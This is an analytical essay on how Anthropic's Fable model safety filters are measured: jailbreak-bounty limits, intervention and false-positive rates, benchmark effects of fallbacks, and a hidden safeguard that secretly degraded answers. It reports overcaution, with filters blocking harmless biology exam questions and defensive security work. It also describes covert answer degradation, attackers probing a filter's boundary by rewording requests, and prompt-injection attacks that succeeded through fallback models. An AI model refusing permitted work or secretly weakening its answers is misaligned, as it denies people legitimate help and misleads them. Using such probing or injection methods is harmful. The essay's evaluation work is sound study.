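If attackers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, an unsuccessful search puts an upper limit on that rate. As with a perfect score on a labelled test, the limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the amount of searching, which is one jailbreak every 333 hours for a 1,000-hour search and one every 25 hours for a 74-hour search. Ten people working full time put in about 400 hours a week, so even the 1,000-hour result does not rule out such a team finding a universal jailbreak within a week or so.

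This calculation assumes that every hour of searching is equally productive, which the evidence contradicts. The UK institute took days to make progress that the bounty hadn't produced in 1,000 hours, and outside experts broke the earlier two-stage system after the bounty's participants had failed. Total hours are hard to interpret without knowing who spent them and which tools they had.

Real attackers may have months to work and can share what they learn. Unlike invited testers, they also risk having Anthropic notice their attempts and close their accounts. Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every universal jailbreak and aims to make them slow and difficult enough to find that it can catch attackers before they cause harm at scale. An unclaimed bounty is reasonable evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find for people like its participants, but it doesn't test whether Anthropic would catch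 someone who found one.

The wording of a negative result matters too. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not count as critical, because a critical jailbreak must also be easy to discover and use.

### Why robustness and interventions can move separately

Attackers are too rare to affect the intervention rate much, but robustness depends entirely on how a filter handles their disguised requests. An update that improves one measure can therefore raise, lower or have no effect on the other.

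When Anthropic replaced its older pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, refusals in live traffic and the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities both fell by about half. The version with a probe refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the two-stage system before it, and had a lower measured vulnerability rate. Those refusal rates come from different models and periods, and the difference in vulnerabilities could easily be due to chance. The July classifier closed one gap in Fable 5 but produced more false positives. Fable 5.1 then had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch and about the same resistance to the automated attacker.

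The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is the most useful of these for judging an update, because the same attacker had the same budget against both. The result is evidence against a large loss of robustness, but the test could miss a smaller one. Suppose an attacker tries each of 30 tasks eight times and succeeds in 12 of the 240 runs, or 5%. If a new filter were twice as easy to break, the attacker would succeed about 24 times. These counts typically vary by three to five by chance, so the test would often detect the doubling, but less reliably if the attacker tends to succeed on the same few tasks every time. An automated attacker would also probably miss a jailbreak that takes human experts several days to develop.

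## Counts from live traffic

A developer has to count interventions in real use to know how often its filters interrupt ordinary users. Anthropic has published several such figures since 2025, but they differ in their units, in the traffic they cover and in what Anthropic compared them with, so they can't be treated as one falling series.

| Figure | What Anthropic counted | Traffic | Baseline | Who judged harmlessness |
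|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% added refusals, first Constitutional Classifiers | Refused conversations | 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai | The same model without filters | Not stated |
| 0.05% refusals, successor system ("87% drop") | Queries marked for refusal | One month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic | The 0.38% above | Not stated |
| Under 5%, June 2026 | Sessions with any trigger | "Early data" on Fable 5 | None | Nobody: the figure includes correct interventions |
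| About 0.03%, June 2026 | Traffic that the hidden safeguard would alter | Anthropic's estimate | None | Nobody: the figure includes intended targets |
| About 85% fewer, August 2026 | Biology fallbacks | Anthropic's tests across its products | Fable 5's filter at launch | Not stated, though Anthropic later applied the figure to benign requests only |
| About 60% fewer, September 2026 | Cybersecurity interventions per session | Claude Code | "Previous safeguards" on Fable 5 | Not stated, though Anthropic also gives 60% for false positives |
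| About 55% fewer, November 2026 | Blocks of all kinds | Early testing in the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork | Fable 5.1 | Nobody: the figure includes correct blocks |

The first two figures come from research on traffic that Anthropic sampled or scored silently. Anthropic published the other five on the day of a release or an update. So none of the seven is clearly a count of what users experienced after a change went live, and the other five are closer to forecasts.

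### From 0.38% to 0.05%

In the sample of 5,000 conversations, the first Constitutional Classifiers led to about 19 more refusals than the model made by itself. Chance alone would move a count of 19 by about four in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 0.3 or 0.45 percentage points. For the successor system, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and called it an 87% drop:

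1 − 0.05/0.38 ≈ 0.87

The 0.38 is a difference between two refusal rates, so it leaves out conversations that the filter stopped but the model would have refused anyway. The 0.05 includes every query that the filter marked. If Anthropic had counted the older system that way too, the 0.38 would have been higher, so the drop looks slightly smaller than it was.

The choice of baseline has a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. In the paper behind the announcement, Cunningham and colleagues also measured a pair of classifiers with the older design, which refused 0.073% of later live traffic. Compared with that figure, 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Neither comparison keeps the model and the users constant, so neither percentage isolates the effect of the new design. But a reader who knows only the 87% figure will probably overestimate that effect.

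Anthropic doesn't explain who decided that the queries were harmless. It may have treated all traffic as harmless, which is reasonable when a filter produces many false positives but less so as they get rarer. If one query in 10,000 was in scope and the filter caught them all, those catches would make up 0.01% of traffic. That is a fifth of a total refusal rate of 0.05%, so the refusal rate on harmless queries would be about 0.04%. If the false positive rate were 0.38%, the same catches would make up only about a fortieth of refusals.

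The 0.05% figure also doesn't reflect how users react to refusals. The system only scored traffic in shadow mode during the month that Anthropic's announcement describes as deployment, so nobody received a refusal and tried again. A live count would include those retries.

### Sessions at Fable 5's launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that the safeguards could block harmless requests by mistake and said that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Some readers mistook this figure, which counts all triggers, for a false positive rate. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Fable AI blocks harmless prompts, frustrating users* (2026) attributes to Anthropic a statement that "false positives" might occur in under 5% of sessions. The title of The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* applies the figure to greetings alone.

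The 5% covers every trigger, including the ones Anthropic wanted, such as those on requests to write an exploit, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. The actual share depends on how many sessions were in scope, which Anthropic did not publish. The 5% is easy to misread as counting only false positives because Anthropic mentioned it in the same sentence as harmless requests.

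An average can also hide users who meet the filter all the time. Suppose that 2% of sessions belong to biologists and security professionals, who trigger the filter in 90% of them, and that everyone else triggers it in 3%. The overall rate is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 3% ≈ 4.7%

This is still under 5%, although the first group can hardly use the model for its work. The situation was probably similar at launch, when the filters sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

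The choice of sessions as the unit drew criticism too. In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, cozypet points out that a session in a chat window may be a single request, while an agent's session can contain hundreds of tool calls over several hours. A 5% session rate therefore means that 5% of requests trigger the filter if each session is one request, but only about 0.017% of calls do if each session has 300 independent calls.

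Long jobs probably trigger the filter in far more than 5% of sessions, but an average that includes many short chats doesn't show this. The consequences of a trigger also differ. A person in a chat sees the notice and can rephrase, but an engineer who left the model working overnight may find in the morning that a weaker model did most of the job.

Anthropic admitted that it chose to be strict at launch. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described them as overeager, imprecise and focused on avoiding missed harms. A filter that starts out blocking nearly a whole subject can later show a large drop in interventions, so the 85% drop Anthropic announced for the August filter partly reflects how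 broad the launch version was.

### The hidden safeguard and its reversal

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard that weakened Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the system card passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic added that the affected traffic would be "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". The passage doesn't define traffic, so the unit could be requests, sessions or the amount of text.

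Together, the two numbers show how misleading the first is on its own. If all the affected traffic came from those organizations, and they used Fable 5 about as much as the average organization, the safeguard would alter at least

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of what they sent. If they used it ten times as much as the average, it would alter at least 3%. A company training its own language models would have had good reason to worry about a safeguard that almost nobody else would ever meet.

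The launch figure for fallbacks also did not include the hidden changes. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and a session in which the safeguard secretly weakened an answer would have counted as one of those sessions.

Criticism came within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model covertly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that the safeguard would hamper people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research, a complaint about false positives as well as secrecy. The next day, an Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers on the API would receive a reason. In a later revision of the system card, Anthropic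 noted that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards.

Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard is relevant to interpreting intervention rates. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while it can target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

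If a filter is visible, someone who wants help designing a training system for a competing model can reword the request until the notice disappears, learning a little about the filter's boundary with each attempt. The easiest way to catch these rewordings is to block a wider range of similar requests, many of them harmless. If the filter is hidden, the same person gets a mediocre answer and can't tell whether the filter intervened or the model just isn't very good at the task. Anthropic could therefore draw the boundary tightly around the requests it most wanted to stop.

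This is why Anthropic's spokesperson warned that, after the reversal, users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers. For the same reason, the 0.03% cannot be assumed to apply to the visible version, which may have a different boundary.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but only Anthropic could check the claim of very few false positives. Programmers who got weakened answers to harmless requests received no notice that they could complain about. Making the safeguard visible would therefore have produced more reports of false positives even if the filter had stayed the same. The count of fallbacks would also have risen, because it would have included changes that Anthropic had previously left out. The intervention rate would then have gone up along with a change that most of the critics wanted.

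### Biology fallbacks in August

Anthropic announced on August 7 that an update to the biology filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% "in our testing" across its products. According to a footnote in the announcement, total fallbacks fell by about 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the Claude Platform, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

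The gap between 85% and these totals depends on how many of each product's fallbacks were about biology. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and nothing else changed, then

fall in all fallbacks = biology's share of fallbacks × 85%

Dividing each total by 85% gives biology's share before the update. Its share afterwards is the remaining 15% of biology fallbacks divided by all remaining fallbacks.

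| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 67/85 = 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 55/85 = 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 17/85 = 20% | 4% |
| Claude Platform | 7% | 7/85 = 8% | 1% |

For people asking health questions on Claude.ai, the update removed two thirds of all fallbacks. Programmers in Claude Code saw a drop of only about one sixth, far less than the 85% figure, because nearly all of their remaining fallbacks had nothing to do with biology. The overall drop across the four products must be between 7% and 67%, but calculating it requires knowing how many fallbacks each product had.

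The shares in the table depend on the assumption that biology fallbacks fell by the same 85% on every product. The drop may have been smaller on Claude Code, because biology requests there are probably more professional than those on Claude.ai, with more genome analysis and fewer questions about blood tests, and the updated filter still stops most professional biology. For example, if 900 of 1,000 biology fallbacks were on Claude.ai and fell by 90%, and the other 100 were on Claude Code and fell by 40%, the total would fall by 810 + 40 = 850, which is still 85%. But biology's share of fallbacks on Claude Code would then have been 17/40, or about 43%, instead of 20%.

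It is safer to conclude only that biology made up at least 67% of fallbacks on Claude.ai and at least 17% on Claude Code, assuming other fallbacks did not fall on their own. Even removing every biology fallback could not have reduced the total by more than biology's share.

The update may have slightly increased other fallbacks. If the old filter fired on the third message of a conversation in the Claude apps, the weaker model usually answered the eighth message too. With the new filter, the conversation may stay on Fable 5 long enough for the eighth message to trigger the cybersecurity filter. In a live count, this would shrink the fall in the total, so the division would understate biology's share. Whether this affects the published figures depends on how Anthropic ran its tests.

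Anthropic's August figure covered all biology fallbacks, including those on virology and other dual-use work that the company still wants to stop. Its September restatement changed the meaning by describing only benign requests. Anthropic said the new biology safeguards "fire 85% less often for benign requests" about elementary biology and medicine than the ones at launch.

The two statements can both be exact only if almost all biology fallbacks at launch were on elementary harmless questions, or if fallbacks on everything else also fell by 85%. The first explanation is plausible, because the launch filter was broad and many more people ask about their health than about viral proteins. The second would mean a large loss of protection. To see why the statements otherwise conflict, suppose that 900 of 1,000 fallbacks at launch were on elementary questions and 100 were on dual-use research.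 If 85% of the first group disappeared and the second stayed the same, the total would fall by 765, or 76.5%. For the total to fall by 85%, 850 of the 900 would have to disappear, or about 94%. Publishing separate falls for elementary and dual-use requests would have settled the matter.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that medical or biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. It omitted the qualification about harmless requests, so a professional biologist could easily have misunderstood the figure.

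These percentages also don't account for a change in the fallback model. At launch, a biology request that triggered the filter went to Opus 4.8. By August, it went to the newer Opus 5, so the remaining fallbacks probably reduced answer quality less.

### Cybersecurity interventions in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and gave the same percentage for two different quantities in its announcement. It wrote that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before" and told Claude Code users to expect an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session.

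Some interventions are correct, so total interventions need not fall by the same percentage as mistaken ones. Suppose the old filter intervened 1,000 times, 900 times by mistake and 100 times correctly. If the new filter makes 60% fewer mistakes and the same number of correct interventions, it intervenes 460 times, a fall of 54%. Both can fall by 60% only if nearly all of the old interventions were mistakes or correct interventions also fell by about 60%. Correct interventions should make up a noticeable share in a coding tool like Claude Code. Very few sessions are likely to be criminal, but the policy also covers penetration testing and exploit writing, which security professionals do for a living.

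A simpler explanation is that Anthropic used "false positives" loosely to mean all the interventions it no longer wants. These include interventions that stopped searches for software vulnerabilities. The old policy prohibited some of those searches, and the new one allows them.

The announcement doesn't divide the 60% between the new permission and better accuracy, although the arithmetic is simple. Let v be the share of old interventions that were on vulnerability searches the new policy allows, and suppose the new filter lets all of these through. If g is the fall in all other interventions, then

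60% = v + (1 − v) × g

| Share of old interventions on searches now allowed (v) | Fall in all other interventions (g) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% |

At one end of the table, the policy change explains none of the drop and the filter has become much more precise. At the other end, the filter treats every request the policy change doesn't cover as it did before. The labelled test of defensive coding rules out the second case, because the old policy already allowed that work and Fable 5.1's filter still blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's did. So v is below 60%, but no published figure narrows it further.

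Even g does not measure accuracy alone. In the system card, Anthropic credits the revised policy with helping to reduce false positives on ordinary defensive work. This makes sense because an engineer usually has to locate a flaw before patching it. When the policy restricted searching for flaws, a request to fix code was very close to the boundary, and a cautious filter would often stop it. Once the policy allows the search, the same request is further from the boundary and passes easily, even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1, which would have pushed g down.

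Anthropic could separate these effects by taking a random sample of the old filter's interventions and labelling each one under both policies. The labels would give v directly and show how many interventions were mistakes under the old rules, and so how much of the 60% any user would recognise as a correction.

The average number of interventions per session can also fall when the number of people interrupted does not. Suppose 30 of 1,000 sessions have interventions. Twenty have one each, and ten long agent sessions have eight each, for a total of 100. After an update, the ten long sessions have two each and the other twenty are unchanged. The total falls to 40, so interventions per session fall by 60%, but 30 sessions still have at least one. The launch figure of under 5% is the share of sessions with any trigger, across all products and categories, so it would be wrong to multiply it by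 0.4 to estimate how often Fable 5.1 interrupts people.

Anthropic's baseline is also vague. "The previous safeguards on Fable 5" could mean the launch version or the July version, whose additional classifier Poireault (2026) described in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. According to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, users soon complained that overly strict filters were blocking many software development tasks. If the July version intervened 150 times for every 100 interventions by the launch version, a 60% drop from July would leave 60 interventions, only 40% fewer than at launch. The system card compares false positives with those at launch, so the announcement and the card may use different baselines.

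The fall probably matters to customers, whatever its exact size. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the programmers who met the filter most often moved to a competitor over the summer, Claude Code's average intervention rate would have fallen slightly even before Anthropic changed anything.

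### Fable 5.2 in November

The falls that Pogorelec reported for Fable 5.2, about 55% overall, 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, allow a similar division to the one for August. If every block belonged to one of the two categories and c is the share that cybersecurity had under Fable 5.1, then

55% = c × 60% + (1 − c) × 40%

which gives c = 75%. Fable's filters cover other things too, such as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If blocks of those kinds stayed the same, cybersecurity's share would have been between 75% and 92%. Since all three percentages are approximate, even the lower figure could be off by about ten points. But cybersecurity almost certainly accounted for most of the remaining blocks across the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork. The Claude Platform is missing from the list, so developers who build on it have no comparable figure for this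 update.

Pogorelec's account of the figures also did not mention a policy change like the one in September. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Better accuracy or a narrower safety margin is therefore a more likely explanation than new permissions, but this evidence does not distinguish between the first two.

Some of the change could also come from a shift in who uses the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through recently expanded programs. When a security firm moves its penetration testers to Mythos, Fable's count loses their sessions and the blocks they caused, so Fable's rate falls even though the filter hasn't changed. This wouldn't affect the 55% if Anthropic's early testing ran both versions on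 the same requests. It could matter a great deal if the testing compared one group of users with an earlier one, because a few specialists can cause a large share of all blocks.

Multiplying the successive drops gives only a rough estimate of the share of original interventions that remain. Two falls of 60% leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the cybersecurity interventions, and falls of 85% and 40% leave 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of the biology ones. These estimates are rough because the September figure is an average per session in Claude Code, while the November one covers blocks on three products, and because part of the first fall came from a change in what the model is allowed to do.

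Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but when each version is compared with the one before, small losses can add up unnoticed. Suppose one update lowers a filter's recall from 95% to 93%, and the next lowers it to 91%. Either loss could go unnoticed in a test of a few hundred harmful requests, but together they would raise the share of harmful requests the filter misses from 5% to 9%. A developer can guard against this by also testing each new version against the oldest one.

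### The missing count of missed harms

Anthropic says that none of these changes weakened its protection. For the August update, the only evidence it gave was its own statement that the new biology filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Its case for September is much stronger because it is based on labelled tests and attack tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter. The company says the resulting safeguards are more precise and still protect against genuine threats.

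Critics pointed out that the reported improvement covered only false positives. claudenews (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's safety story is getting harder to trust* that these "are only half the problem" and that a fall in interventions could be real progress or "a quiet loosening of guardrails dressed up as refinement". Kelly argued in *Claude Fable 5.1* that whatever screening the old interventions did now happens less often too. Kelly was writing for Waxell, which sells software for monitoring AI agents and benefits if customers distrust the developer's filters.

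Kelly's argument is weaker than it sounds, because removing an intervention on a harmless patch loses no protection, and Kelly concedes that the interventions were mostly friction. Neither critic presents evidence that the filters now miss more, though both are right that the published record has a gap. Anthropic's announcements in August, September and November gave percentages for the fall in interventions, but none came with a rate of missed harms on the same traffic. The laboratory tests partly fill this gap for cybersecurity, but the August announcement leaves it almost entirely open for biology, where Anthropic fears the worst outcomes.

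A partial answer should have taken little work. If Anthropic ran the old and new filters on the same requests to get its 85% figure, it already had a list of requests that the old filter stopped and the new one lets through. Suppose the list held 8,500 of 10,000 original fallbacks, and reviewers labeled a random 1,000 of them. If they found no harmful or dual-use research, the true share would probably be below 0.3%, or about 26 requests in the whole list. If they found 20 cases, the new filter would be letting through roughly 170 requests that Anthropic says it should stop. Readers would have learned far more about safety from either result, printed beside the 85%, than from the 85% alone.

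This kind of review requires someone to read the requests, which is becoming harder for part of Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 partly to identify false positives. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers choose no retention until a new system is ready. Under that system, customers will store the data themselves, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Anthropic could presumably still count how often its filters intervene for these customers, but it would have to rely on their reports to learn which interventions were mistakes.

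## Tests by users and outside evaluators

People outside Anthropic cannot count interventions in live traffic, but anyone with an account can send Fable a list of harmless questions, record which ones the filter stops, and publish the result. Some of these tests have found rates many times higher than Anthropic's own.

### 120 exam questions

In June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5's safety filter on MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, which fell into three groups: subjects that should never trigger a safety filter (mathematics, philosophy and econometrics), ordinary coursework close to restricted subjects (high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine), and subjects the filter targets (virology and computer security). A script sent each question separately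 to Fable 5 through Claude Code, then sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
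| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. Each time, the script got an error message and no answer from a weaker model, so these were false refusals as well as false positives.

If the 120 questions were a random sample from a larger pool with the same mix of subjects, the 95% confidence interval for the overall block rate would be about 28% to 45%. The results for single subjects are much less certain. The testers emphasise that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the filter treated the two subjects alike. The filter blocked no computer security questions, but its true block rate for that subject could be as high as 18%. The broad pattern is not in doubt, though, because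 the filter blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and none of the other 60.

Most of these blocks were probably intended, since Anthropic had chosen to launch with almost all biology questions blocked. The test gives an idea of how much that choice hindered students and teachers.

### How 36% fits with under 5% of sessions

A block rate of 36% on this test is compatible with Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions, because half of the test questions came from the four subjects where the filter fired, and very few ordinary sessions do. Suppose that a share x of sessions contains one question like those 60, and that the filter never fires in any other session. Then

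share of sessions with a trigger = x × 43/60 ≈ x × 72%

If x is 3%, the filter triggers in about 2% of sessions. This rate stays under 5% as long as x is below 7%, which is plausible for a model that people use heavily for programming and office work. The same filter would have had a trigger rate of 0% on a test with only mathematics questions and 100% on one with only high-school biology questions.

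Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, quotes Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai, who mistook Anthropic's 5% average for a false positive rate and reported significantly more blocks in SECStrike.ai's own tests. A security company that tests with security prompts should expect more blocks than average, even if Anthropic's figure is right.

Other outside results vary just as widely with the material tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected figures from several professional evaluators. For *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) ran 200 tasks that involved fixing real security flaws. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran 10,552 attempts at biology tasks on the day Fable 5.1 came out.

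| Material | Model | Share refused or handed to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 vulnerability fixes (Compagna) | Fable 5 | 0% |
| Intelligence Index, ten mixed tests (Artificial Analysis) | Fable 5 | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | Fable 5 | About 35% |
| 120 exam questions | Fable 5 | 36% |
| TxBench-PP, 100 biology tasks (LatchBio) | Fable 5.1 | 93% |

### Working out which model answered

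Fallbacks also make it hard for evaluators to know what they are testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code passed a flagged task to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal, and the evaluator had to decide whether to count it as a failure or retry the question on Opus 4.8.

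That decision can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With fallbacks to Opus 4.8, it got 93.18% and came second. When every refusal counted as a failure, it got 55.56% and came 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore answered about 38% of the questions correctly after the filter stopped Fable 5, so the filter must have stopped at least that many. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the index alone would not reveal this effect.

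The results from Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that Opus 4.8 took over in about 15% of tasks, but the evaluators reported that 35% were refused. The two shares presumably cover different sets of tasks.

Automated pipelines can miss refusals. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026) describes PeerRank, a benchmark in which language models answer and grade each other's questions. Its software recorded all 110 of Fable 5's calls in one run as successful, because a refusal arrives as a normal response with no text. Caura.ai, the company behind the benchmark, later found four refusals by hand, on questions about how DNA differs from RNA, how CRISPR works, how mitosis differs from meiosis, and how a cell divides. All four questions failed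 again on another day, while questions about the formula of water and the atomic number of carbon went through. The field that should name the filter was empty, so Caura.ai could not prove that a filter, rather than the model itself, had caused the refusals.

In the next run, six of Fable 5's 200 answers were blank. The judges gave each blank about 1 out of 10, and Fable 5 finished third with an average of 8.35. Leaving out the six blanks raises its average to about 8.58, above the winner's 8.48. Caura.ai sells tools for governing AI agents and has an interest in showing that crude safeguards cause problems, but readers can check this calculation from the figures given here.

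Some evaluators did not test Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known benchmark of reasoning puzzles, declined to send the model its private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

### Debugging scores after the July redeployment

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the additional classifier Anthropic had trained in response to Amazon's report. BridgeBench, an independent coding benchmark, then reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9.

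Many users believed that Anthropic had made the model itself worse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) says BridgeBench's rerun showed that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A benchmark score can't show this by itself, since outsiders can't inspect the model. But the score fell in debugging, where Anthropic had warned of more false positives, which is consistent with paddo's explanation.

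The size of the fall probably depends on how BridgeBench scored interrupted tasks. If each one scored zero and the rest went as well as before, the classifier stopped about 70% of the tasks:

1 − 25.9/86.2 ≈ 0.70

If Opus 4.8 finished the interrupted tasks instead, it must have done very badly on them, because even sending it every task would only lower the score to what Opus 4.8 gets on its own. The first explanation seems more likely because Opus 4.8 is a capable programmer. In that case, the 60-point drop greatly overstates the loss for users who still get an answer from Opus 4.8 when a request is blocked.

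Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* is better evidence of the cause because it covers both work the classifier should affect and work it shouldn't.

| Test | June | July | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | About 65% | 54.8% | 45.3% |
| Diagnosing faults from system data | 69.67% | 50.33% | Not given |
| Connecting software components | 61.33% | 59.33% | Not given |
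| Professional tasks for agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | Not given |

Fable 5 solved 243 of the 480 professional tasks, compared with 246 in June, which suggests that the model had not become weaker in general. Nearly all the drop was in diagnosing faults, which fits Anthropic's description of the classifier. Fable 5 still beat Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points overall, so programmers kept part of its advantage despite the interruptions.

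### The same model under two sets of safeguards

Running the same model with and without a filter is a cleaner way to measure how much the filter lowers performance. Outsiders can't do this because Anthropic restricts access to the Mythos versions, so the best comparison comes from Anthropic. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 difficult tasks, many in science and engineering, that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%.

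Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 is uncertain by about 5 points either way. paddo is probably right that the gap is real, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. The public leaderboard gives the older Fable 5 a score of 44.5%, close to the 42.0% that Anthropic measured. This suggests Anthropic's setup is sound, but it isn't a check on that gap.

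In a launch-page footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". This suggests that Anthropic ran the benchmark with an older filter than the one it released. If so, the gap for customers may be smaller. paddo also writes that none of the tasks involve cybersecurity, which would make every intervention a mistake. Anthropic's description only partly supports this claim, because it lists the kinds of work the benchmark emphasises, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, but not all 66 tasks.

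The gap in scores does not measure the intervention rate. If every interrupted attempt scored zero, the filter stopped about 8% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If a weaker model took over and solved 30% of the interrupted tasks, the filter must have intervened in about one attempt in six. Digital Applied (2026) reported that in June, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at an earlier version of the benchmark fell back to Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5.

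Fallbacks can also make a system less safe. paddo points to one of Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. In that test, 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to a weaker model, and all the successful attacks came through those requests rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison is not entirely fair to the weaker model, since the filter may have sent it the most dangerous attempts. But Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks behaves slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 on its own, because the weaker models sometimes help with things that Mythos 5.1 would turn down.

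### Complaints from security and biology professionals

At launch, many of the angriest reports came from people who work in computer security. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as writing that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". The security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) cites Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, as saying that requests for routine incident response and basic forensic work went to Opus 4.8.

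These complaints can't be used to estimate how often the filter intervenes. Suppose 50,000 security professionals tried Fable 5 in its first week. The filter would have interrupted 1,000 of them at a rate of 2% and 40,000 at a rate of 80%. A reporter could easily find three people with complaints in either case, and people who had no trouble seldom post about it. Compagna's test, which does allow an estimate, found no refusals in 200 security tasks in the same week, so a true rate above 1.5% on such tasks is unlikely.

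The wording of a task may explain part of the disagreement. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models a set of web programming tasks, one of which was worded like a penetration test report. Fable 5 failed that task on all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. Three attempts is a very small sample. Still, security professionals would often write requests like that report, while ordinary programmers would write requests more like Compagna's tasks.

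Even so, complaints show who was affected and what work they were doing, which an average does not, and readers can compare that work with the written policy. Much of Palmiotti's field is offensive work that Anthropic meant to restrict, although reading a blog post is not. Lee's examples are stronger evidence against the filter, because Anthropic's policy classes incident response and log analysis as benign. If Lee's account is right, the filter was wrongly interfering with defenders' work by Anthropic's own standard.

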